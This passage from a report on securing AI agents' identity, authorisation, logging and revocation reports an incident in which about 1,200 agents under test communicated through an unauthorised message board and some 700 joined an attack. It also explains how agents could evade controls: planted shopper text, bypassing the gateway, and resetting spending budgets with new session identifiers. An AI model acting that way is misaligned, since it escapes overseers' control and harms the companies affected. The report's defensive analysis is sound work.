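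The policy engine checks requests that pass through the gateway, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If the operations agent's execution role can also restart services directly, code in the virtual machine can bypass the gateway and the engine, so the role still has to be narrow. To enforce the rule, the owner has to remove the restart permission from the role and put the restart tool behind the gateway with its own credentials.

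Staff who don't know Cedar can describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model draft it. AWS then checks that the tools and parameters in the draft exist, and converts the rule into a mathematical formula to find mistakes such as a rule that permits everything or a condition that no request can meet.

These checks can't establish that a valid rule is the one its author wanted. For example, AWS's documentation describes a requirement that refunds be limited to "$500 or less", but gives a Cedar rule that permits refunds when the amount is below 500. The rule doesn't permit a refund of exactly $500, which meets the requirement. Because the rule is valid and does something sensible, it would pass both checks. This mistake wastes some of a customer-service worker's time, but the same slip in a rule that forbids something could allow a request that should be blocked. An owner can catch these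 mistakes by testing values at and on either side of each limit.

A model that drafts a rule for an administrator is much less risky than one that writes rules while an agent is running, because the administrator can read the draft before it takes effect and the conversation contains no text from shoppers.

### When permitted calls add up to a harmful sequence

Cedar evaluates each request separately. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, notes that the same request always gets the same answer, regardless of what happened before. This makes decisions easy to audit and to analyse mathematically, but it rules out limits that apply across several calls.

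AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives examples in which every call passes its own check. One agent looks up a customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number. Another places a series of orders, each just below the amount that would need approval.

In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies to AgentCore. Its owners write these in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. A rule can require that the account number in a transfer match the one that an earlier lookup returned, that steps happen in a certain order, or that the total spent stay below a budget. With a budget B, the engine allows a new purchase of amount a only if

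(sum of earlier purchases) + a ≤ B

Suppose an agent may spend up to $500 in a session, and only orders above $100 need approval. Five orders of $90 come to $450, so the engine allows them. A sixth would bring the total to $540, so the engine denies it, even though a $90 order needs no approval.

A rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares if, within the past hour, somebody approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares. The rule only checks that a matching approval exists, so one approval would permit two identical sales within the hour. A company that wants one sale per approval has to count the sales as well.

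A temporal policy also covers only one session's history. According to AWS, the customer's software generates the session identifier and sends it with each request. If an agent's code can pick a new identifier, it can start again with an empty history, and over k sessions it could spend up to k times the per-session limit. The owner should have a trusted program assign identifiers and should set a separate daily or monthly limit.

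Surapani and colleagues name two main gaps that remain in authorisation for agents: limits on accumulated actions and enforcement while the agent runs. Temporal policies fill part of the first gap for calls that go through one gateway in one session. They do not cover an agent that gathers a little private data in each of fifty sessions, or through two gateways.

Several research systems that Zhou and Zhang survey also check histories. VIGIL verifies the order of tool calls and how values move between them, and SEAgent looks for forbidden patterns in a graph of agents' interactions. Such monitors can enforce rules only on the calls they observe. Bounded Agents records each session's actions and budget to block prohibited combinations. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time, so that two purchases can't claim the same remaining budget.

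### Limits on spending and the number of calls

An agent can run up a large bill using only permitted calls. Help Net Security reports a case from Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions.

These figures work out to more than 250 calls a minute at roughly $3.30 each. A rate limit of 20 calls a minute would have slowed the loss to about $4,000 an hour, but if nobody had noticed overnight, eight hours at that rate would have cost about $32,000. The agent therefore also needs a cap on total calls. A cap of 500 calls for the task would have limited the loss to about $1,700, however fast the agent made calls.

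AgentCore's gateway has been able to enforce per-user rate limits since August 2026. The owner can limit the number of requests, the amount of text a model processes and the time a connection stays open, over periods of a second or a minute. AWS offers all three because a loop produces many requests, while long reasoning may use a lot of text in only a few requests. The short periods are suited to catching a runaway loop. To limit the total over a whole session, the owner can add a temporal policy.

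Spending alerts usually arrive too late to do the same job. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) notes that AWS's budget feature relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. In a case from May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account to scan a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large servers, then repeatedly deployed duplicates of the whole setup. The operator noticed a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30, which AWS eventually reduced to $1,894. Members of the network thought a $5-a-month server could have done the work.

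The operator could have prevented this with an account-wide rule that blocks large servers. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant whom InfoQ quotes, recommends such rules because an agent that can start only small servers can do only limited damage. InfoQ advises running each agent's work in a separate account, where the company can block expensive servers without affecting anyone else.

The same reasoning applies to the models an agent can call. In another case that InfoQ describes, attackers stole the keys to a small agency's chatbot and spent $14,000 on AI models in a day. The agency usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. It had built the chatbot to use one of the cheaper models, but the keys gave access to every model. Restricting them to the one the chatbot used would have made the theft less lucrative, though even a cheap model can become expensive if nobody limits the number of calls.

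A hard limit can cause harm if it stops an agent partway through a task. For example, an accounting agent that reaches its limit after debiting one account but before crediting another leaves the books wrong. The owner can reduce this risk by checking the remaining budget before each transaction and reserving enough to finish it.

### Deriving rules from the task

Rules written in advance work well for limits that rarely change, such as who may restart the checkout service, but less well for limits that depend on the task. Someone might ask an agent to "find out why the checkout page is slow and fix it" without mentioning logs, a restart or any particular service. Researchers have therefore built systems that derive permissions from the task or adjust them as it proceeds. The descriptions in the table come from Zhou and Zhang, except for how Progent's policy changes, which comes from Parkinson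 and colleagues.

| System | Where the limits come from | What it controls | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A policy that it narrows automatically and widens only with approval | Tool calls and their arguments | Who may approve a wider policy |
| MiniScope | The agent's proposed plan | Permissions for the session | How finely the service divides its permissions |
| Conseca | Context that the designers have marked as trusted | Actions during the task | Whether that context deserves trust |
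| DRIFT | A planned sequence of functions, which it may revise | The sequence and the arguments | What may cause a revision |
| ToolFence | Structured rules | Tools, budgets and where sensitive arguments came from | An accurate record of each value's origin |

MiniScope chooses permissions that cover the agent's plan. If the plan is to read the checkout logs and restart the service, it would choose permissions for those two actions and leave out deletion. It also forwards the agent's requests itself, so the agent never holds a reusable credential. But permissions that fit a plan can still be too broad for the task. If the plan includes sending the logs to an outside analysis service, the permissions will allow that disclosure even if the task doesn't require it. MiniScope also can't choose a permission that doesn't exist. If a mail service offers only a "send mail" permission, the agent can't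 be limited to writing to Alice.

The user grants authority before the agent's plan is complete, so Zhou and Zhang want the first grant to allow useful discovery but limit the actions that can follow. The operations agent, for example, might be free to read logs and metrics but have to ask before changing anything.

People who have to approve many requests may stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, but those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

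If a model writes the limits, planted text may influence them too. A system that uses only trusted context, as Conseca does, can derive its policy from Ana's sentence and the company's own documents before the agent opens a log, so the shopper's text can't affect the policy. A system that revises its policy during the task can adapt when the agent discovers that the database caused the fault, but by then the model proposing the revision may have read the shopper's instruction. Progent reduces this risk by requiring approval to widen the policy. Narrowing needs no approval, so planted text could still make the task fail.

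A call can be relevant to the task without being permitted. Zhou and Zhang make this point about Task Shield, which checks whether an action contributes to what the user asked for. For example, deleting last year's invoices would help free space on a full disk, but that doesn't mean anyone has authorised it.

Strict policies also stop useful work, and small error rates accumulate over a task. Suppose a policy wrongly denies 2% of the calls that an agent needs, independently of one another, and a repair takes twelve calls. The chance that the agent gets through without a wrongful denial is

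0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

More than one repair in five would run into at least one denial. Sometimes the agent could find another way or ask Ana. But if denials become common enough, the owner will probably grant a broader permission to stop them.

A test of such a system therefore has to measure, on the same tasks, how often attacks succeed, how often the agent completes its work, and how often the system denies a call it should have allowed. Measuring attacks alone would give a perfect score to a policy that refuses everything. Zhou and Zhang's survey compares systems by what each controls and assumes, and lists better benchmarks among the field's open problems.

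### Permissions that grow and shrink

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a compromise between broad permissions and constant approvals. An agent starts with a small baseline and can request more permissions within limits its owner sets. Each addition expires after a fixed time, and holding it uses up a budget that gradually refills. The component that issues credentials enforces these rules, so a misled model can't grant itself permissions.

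The price of additional permissions depends partly on how powerful they are. One suggested scale counts permission to read as 1, to write as 3 and to administer as 9. If the operations agent borrows permission to read one more log and restart one service, its permissions above baseline total 1 + 3 = 4, counting the restart as a write.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a combination that the company has prohibited. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally, all in the same session. If φ is the fraction of the combination that the session has already acquired, the multiplier is

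s = 1 / (1 − φ)

When a session has one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. When it has two, the multiplier is 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, regardless of the agent's remaining budget. A session keeps a property even after the permission that added it expires, because what the agent has read remains in its context.

Proposals to make users spend tokens for access predate AI agents. A 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed giving intelligence staff risk tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average employee with a Secret clearance view one document for a day. Later designers of such schemes worried that budgeting would burden users, and that people might spend leftover tokens before they expired. A planning model can compare the tokens required for different actions at every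 step without adding to that burden. But the threat of an audit wouldn't deter it from spending them, and it has no built-in incentive to save, so developers would have to make saving tokens one of its goals.

Parkinson and colleagues present a design but don't show how well it would work in practice. Administrators set the prices, which don't estimate likely loss. The budget limits how much extra authority an agent holds over time, but it doesn't limit the harm from a single action, such as restarting the wrong service, which requires permission only for a moment.

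Prohibiting this combination would also interfere with the operations agent's ordinary repairs. The web shop's logs contain text that shoppers typed, which is untrusted, and may contain their addresses, which are sensitive. After reading them, the agent would have two of the three properties, so the issuer would not let it restart anything for the rest of the session. Using a sub-agent wouldn't help, because sub-agents inherit the properties. Ana would have to start a new session for the restart, or the company would have to remove customers' details from the logs before the agent reads them.

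## How can an organisation see who used an agent, and withdraw access?

Even an agent with a narrow role and strict rules can take a permitted action at the wrong time. Suppose the database restarts at 09:14 while an engineer is repairing it, and the cloud platform's log attributes the restart to the operations agent. The company needs to find out who was using the agent, and it may have to stop that person, the agent or both.

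### Joining five records

An investigator has to connect the person who made a request, the program that passed it on, the agent, the tool call and the effect. The records of these are usually in different systems.

| What happened | Where the record is | What the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asked why the sales report was late | Chat tool | Ben, 09:11 |
| The chat tool called the runtime | Runtime's access log | Chat tool's role, session 48 |
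| The agent started work | Runtime's session log | Operations agent, version 7, session 48 |
| The model proposed a restart | Agent's trace, a step-by-step record of its work | Session 48, call 3, restart the database |
| The database restarted | Cloud platform's log | Operations agent's execution role, 09:14 |

None of these entries contains both Ben's name and the restart. The session number connects the runtime's logs to the trace, but the investigator has to match Ben's message and the restart to that session by time. If the agent receives 30 requests an hour and spends four minutes on each, it has an average of 30/60 × 4 = 2 requests in progress, so the investigator often can't tell from the time alone who caused the restart.

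The company can avoid this guesswork if the chat tool logs the session number next to Ben's name and the runtime attaches the session and call numbers to every request it sends. A delegated token also helps if the service that receives it logs both names.

The record should also include what the agent read. If a shopper planted the instruction to restart the database, the five entries would point to Ben, who only asked about a report. Booth and colleagues want systems to track where prompts and data came from, so that a company can consider their origin when deciding what an agent may do.

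When staff lend agents their own passwords, the log can't distinguish the employee from the agent. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* describes such lending as common. The distinction matters most for payments and health records, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction.

### What AWS logs by default

AWS records requests to its services in a log called CloudTrail. According to BeyondTrust, CloudTrail shows by default when somebody creates an agent, a code interpreter or a browser, or attaches a role to one. It doesn't show when somebody runs a command in an agent's virtual machine or submits code to an interpreter, unless the owner has switched on data events, which are more detailed log entries. With the default settings, the company could therefore see that Ben had created an agent, but not that he had used a command to take an existing agent's credentials.

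Data events show who made the request, when, from which network address and to which agent. They don't include the command or code, which may be in another log or not be logged at all.

| Action | CloudTrail by default | With data events | Where the content is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an agent | Logged | Logged | In the creation record |
| Run a command in a runtime or harness | Not logged | Caller, time and agent | A log that AWS creates automatically |
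| Submit code to an interpreter | Not logged | Caller, time and interpreter | A log that the owner has to set up |
| Control a browser | Not logged | Caller, time and browser | AWS records only details of the session |

Switching on data events after an incident doesn't recover the missing entries. BeyondTrust recommends four types of data event, which cover runtimes, endpoints, interpreters and browsers. Its list of affected requests includes the command call but not an ordinary invocation, so an owner should send the agent a test question and check that the request appears in the log.

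To connect a caller to a command, an investigator has to match two logs. The CloudTrail entry that BeyondTrust publishes includes a session identifier and a trace identifier, which would make matching easy if the other log also has them. But the entry identifies the caller only by role, so for requests made through the chat tool, the investigator also needs that tool's records to identify Ben.

The logs need protection as well. In BeyondTrust's test, the interpreter's log recorded the submitted code and the response, which contained the stolen credentials. Anyone who could read that log could have used the credentials until they expired.

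BeyondTrust suggests an alert for commands that contact the local service that supplies credentials. This is easy to set up and would catch a careless attacker. But it searches only the text of the command, so it would miss a command that runs a script containing the same request.

An attacker who controls an agent may also try to alter its log. Booth and colleagues ask how agents can record their actions and intentions in a way that others can verify and nobody can tamper with. One established method is a hash chain. A hash function H turns text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same code. The logging system computes a code for each entry from the entry itself and the previous code:

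hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes the third entry, h₃ and every later code change too. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the codes, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest code where the agent's role can't write. Investigators can't use the chain to find an action that nobody logged. They also can't use it to verify the model's intentions, because the model's stated reason for a restart is just text it generated.

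### Stopping an agent that is already running

Suppose the company learns at 15:00 that a thief has been using Ana's login. The operations agent is partway through a task for the thief. It has sent the storage agent a request to free disk space and has scheduled a restart for midnight. If the company only removes Ana's permission to invoke the agent, it completes part of the first step below and none of the others.

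1. Block new calls. The company adds an explicit denial for Ana's role and disables her login. It also removes her from the chat channel and from any schedule or alert she can edit, since the thief could otherwise reach the agent through those.
2. End the sessions. The runtime checked the thief's right to call when the request arrived, and the agent can continue without another message. An AgentCore session can last eight hours, so one that began at 14:55 could run until 22:55. Ending it may erase files in the virtual machine, so investigators should first copy any they need if they can do so quickly.
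3. Invalidate the tokens. The agent may have tokens for other services, and the thief may have copied some of them. Ending the session doesn't affect the copies.
4. Stop the sub-agents. The storage agent runs in its own session under its own role. It has already accepted the request and will carry on deleting files unless someone stops it too.
5. Cancel queued actions. The midnight restart is now an entry in a scheduler, which will run it under the scheduler's or the agent's role. Neither depends on Ana's account.

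Tokens are the hardest part of withdrawing access. The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* describes a joint ServiceNow and Okta control that blocks new token requests from an agent acting beyond its intended scope. This doesn't by itself cancel the tokens the agent already has, and many services accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer again.

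Token exchange can make the delay longer, because cancelling the original token normally leaves the new one valid. Suppose each token lasts for a time L, the company withdraws Ana's access at time t, and nobody tells the server that exchanges tokens. The agent could exchange her token just before it expires, and the next agent could do the same. After n exchanges, the last token expires as late as

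t + (n + 1)L

With one-hour tokens and two exchanges, access that the company withdrew at 15:00 could last until almost 18:00. The server can prevent this by checking at each exchange that Ana still has access, and by never letting a new token outlast the old one.

The company can block actions on AWS itself more quickly by adding a deny policy to the operations agent's execution role. AWS checks a role's policies at every request, so this also blocks credentials that the thief has already copied. But it also stops the agent for everyone else, possibly halfway through someone's repair.

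Some access remains after all five steps. If the agent revealed a database password, the company has to change it. If the agent created an account, as ServiceNow's agent did in Costello's test, somebody has to find and remove that account. So the company can't finish withdrawing access until it has read the record of what the agent did.

### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Suppose another engineer, Dana, has set up a nightly job that also uses the storage agent. Shutting down that agent would stop the thief's request but break Dana's job.

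VERA, a research system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, handles this with a graph in which each arrow is a delegation. A company can revoke one arrow, and an agent that several people share keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid:

Ana → operations agent → storage agent

Dana → nightly job → storage agent

If the company revokes Ana's delegation, the storage agent still has a path from Dana, so it can continue her work. But it should refuse the thief's request, so it has to check the path each request came through, not just whether some path is valid.

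The two paths would not be independent if Ana had set up the nightly job herself. Both would then begin with her, and disabling her account should cut both.

Delegation paths also have to lead back to a person. Suppose the operations agent and the storage agent have each delegated work to the other, and Ana's delegation was the only one from a person. After the company revokes it, each agent still has a delegation from the other. A system that only counts remaining delegations would leave both agents running. To stop them, it has to trace each delegation back to a person.

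Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast the right to read its source. If the operations agent summarised a folder for Ana and stored the summary in its memory, revoking her access to the folder doesn't delete the summary. The company needs a record of such copies to delete them.

A delegation graph also covers only recorded delegations. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident during OpenAI's tests of its agents. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. A graph of approved delegations would not have included those messages. To stop agents that coordinate like this, a company has to end all their sessions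 or cut off their network access.

### Agents that nobody uses

Many agents keep their access simply because nobody switches them off. Arrakis Security, which sells security for agents, examined thousands of them in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks in 2026. Help Net Security reports these results:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Enabled agents that had not run in 60 days | About 76% |
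| Agents that had not run in 180 days | 44% |
| Dormant agents that an outsider could start | About a quarter |
| Agents with at least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% |
| Agents connected to at least one sensitive service | 70% |
| Of those, agents with no verified protection against data leaks on that connection | 99.4% |
| Agents with keys or tokens that never expire in their settings | 19% |
| Agents with at least one recorded weakness | 82% |
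| Of those, agents with two or more | 46% |

Outsiders could start the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address to which another program sends a message when something happens. The sender can sign the message with a shared secret so the receiver can verify its source. Without a signature, anyone who learns the address may be able to start the agent, which then runs with whatever credentials it still has. Other unsecured triggers accepted messages from addresses they should have rejected, or accepted the same message twice.

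If about 76% of agents are dormant and outsiders could start a quarter of those, then roughly 19% of all enabled agents (0.76 × 0.25) are both unused and open to outsiders. That is most of the 22.9% with an unsecured trigger, assuming both figures count the same agents. A company that switched off its dormant agents would close most of its unsecured triggers without repairing any.

The figures come from a vendor's own customers, so they don't show how common these problems are elsewhere. Customers who buy such a product may have more agents than other companies, or manage them more carefully. An agent that prepares a quarterly report sits idle for about 90 days between reports, so it would count as dormant under the 60-day threshold. The 180-day figure is therefore better evidence of neglect. "No verified protection" may mean that Arrakis couldn't confirm a safeguard that existed. The study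 counts weaknesses and doesn't report how many outsiders used them.

Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis, gives a plausible reason for the neglect: "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". A company could give each agent a named owner and an expiry date, and disable any agent whose owner doesn't renew it. Disabling is safer than deleting because the agent can be turned back on if somebody still needs it, for example to produce a quarterly report.

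Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents* describes a product that does some of this for AgentCore. It imports a customer's agents into a registry, assigns each a human owner, logs tool calls and authorisation decisions, and lets an administrator deactivate an agent in one action. An agent's owner is responsible for it but often isn't the person who asked for a particular restart, so the company still needs to log the caller's name.

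Manual review becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Biometric Update cites a forecast by Gartner, a consultancy, that an average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028. Reviewing 150,000 agents once a year, at ten minutes each, would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 14 people. The forecast may be far too high, but reviewing even a tenth as many agents would keep one person busy all year.

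### Who controls the agents' identities

Anyone who can manage agents' identities may be able to take them over, so the company also has to restrict who can manage them. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role in Entra for staff who manage agents, and documented it as limited to agent-related objects. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* shows that the role's permissions extended well beyond those objects.

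An application in Entra signs in under an identity called a service principal. Someone with the Agent ID Administrator role could make themselves the owner of almost any application's service principal, add a credential to it and sign in as that application, with all its permissions. In a demonstration, Silverfort's test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role, which gives control of a company's whole directory.

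The cause was probably a missing check in Entra. Microsoft built agent identities as a special kind of service principal, and the role needed permission to change their owners. Silverfort thinks Entra applied this permission without confirming that the service principal belonged to an agent.

An attacker needed the role first, according to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation* (2026), and few companies had assigned it. But an administrator might have assigned it freely, because Entra's screens didn't mark it as privileged, although the documentation did. An attacker with the role would usually have had something worth taking over, since about 99% of the customer organisations Silverfort looked at had at least one privileged service principal. Slightly more than half of the organisations already used agent identities, and almost half of those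 had over 100.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 26 March and had fully rolled out a fix by 9 April. The role can no longer change the owners of service principals that don't belong to agents.

This role can still manage agents, which is its purpose. If the operations agent can delete storage, someone who can make themselves its owner may be able to delete storage too. The company should therefore assign this role as carefully as the most powerful permissions its agents have. Where the platform allows it, the company should also separate the right to disable an agent from the right to change its owner or credentials, so that on-call staff can stop an agent without being able to impersonate it.

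A complete log wouldn't necessarily have exposed the flaw. Changes of ownership are ordinary administrative work, so an investigator would have had to compare the administrator's role with the type of object they changed. Silverfort recommends alerts for every change of ownership and every new credential on a service principal, with particular attention to privileged principals.

### NIST's project on agent identity

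No common standard yet covers the whole path from a person's request to its effect, or the whole process of withdrawing access. NIST is considering a project on both at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products. Booth and colleagues' concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026.

The paper asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. On authorisation, it asks how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and whether policies can change when the agent gains a new tool. It also raises the problem that an agent might combine several records that Ben may read individually into a result he shouldn't see. On auditing, it asks how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation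 so that nobody can later deny either.

The project would cover agents used inside an organisation, for example in office work, security and software development. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. The standards being considered include SCIM, which lets one system create, update and remove identities in others. SCIM could help a company remove an agent's identity everywhere at once, but it would still have to deal with running sessions and tokens.

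The NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the page's term for AI). As of autumn 2026, the page still listed the project as "soliciting comments", and the NCCoE was using the responses to decide the project's scope. The practice guide that the concept paper promises, with an example system and instructions for building it, is therefore some way off.

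NIST's blog post, which also draws on the comments, argues that companies are repeating old mistakes, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, and that existing standards already address many of them. It also points to unfinished work, including a draft called Transaction Tokens that would carry information about the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents. This would help limit each agent's authority and reconstruct events later.

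The post adds that approvals given out of habit weaken the record too. A log entry may prove that Ana clicked a button, but not that she understood what she was approving.

### The Blueprint Alliance

Withdrawing access takes several steps partly because different companies' products issue the tokens, run the sessions and watch for attacks. On 22 September 2026 the Blueprint Alliance, a group that includes AWS, Google Cloud, Okta, CrowdStrike, Salesforce and ServiceNow, announced that its members would work on this together. Campus Technology's *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the group started from a design by Okta.

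Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026) sets out an architecture for finding, limiting, monitoring and stopping agents. Each agent would have its own identity and an accountable owner. When a monitoring product detects a threat, the company could slow the agent down, revoke its tokens, end its sessions or cut it off from the network. To restore the agent afterwards, the company would verify it again and return its access in stages.

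For this to work across products, a warning in one has to cause action in another. The members plan to use existing protocols, including the Shared Signals Framework, through which one system can notify others of a security event. For example, CrowdStrike's software might detect that a thief has taken over Ana's laptop and notify Okta, which could then log her out of her applications. The notification could stop the storage agent only if the system that runs the agent also receives it and can tell which tasks began with Ana.

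So far the alliance has published principles and an architecture. Its members say they are building and testing the connections and will regularly publish joint results, but they don't appear to have published any in the first weeks after the announcement. SC Media's *Okta* reports that Okta is the only identity provider among the founders. Microsoft, Okta's largest competitor, hasn't joined, so a company that uses Microsoft Entra can't assume that these signals will reach the system that issues its agents' tokens.

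SC Media also notes the absence of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have joined a separate alliance that ServiceNow formed around its own control product, which also includes AWS and Okta. According to The Paypers, Okta and ServiceNow want open standards that would let a company revoke an agent's access on several platforms at once. Until products support such a standard, the company has to list the systems each agent can reach and practise revoking the agent's access to each one in advance.
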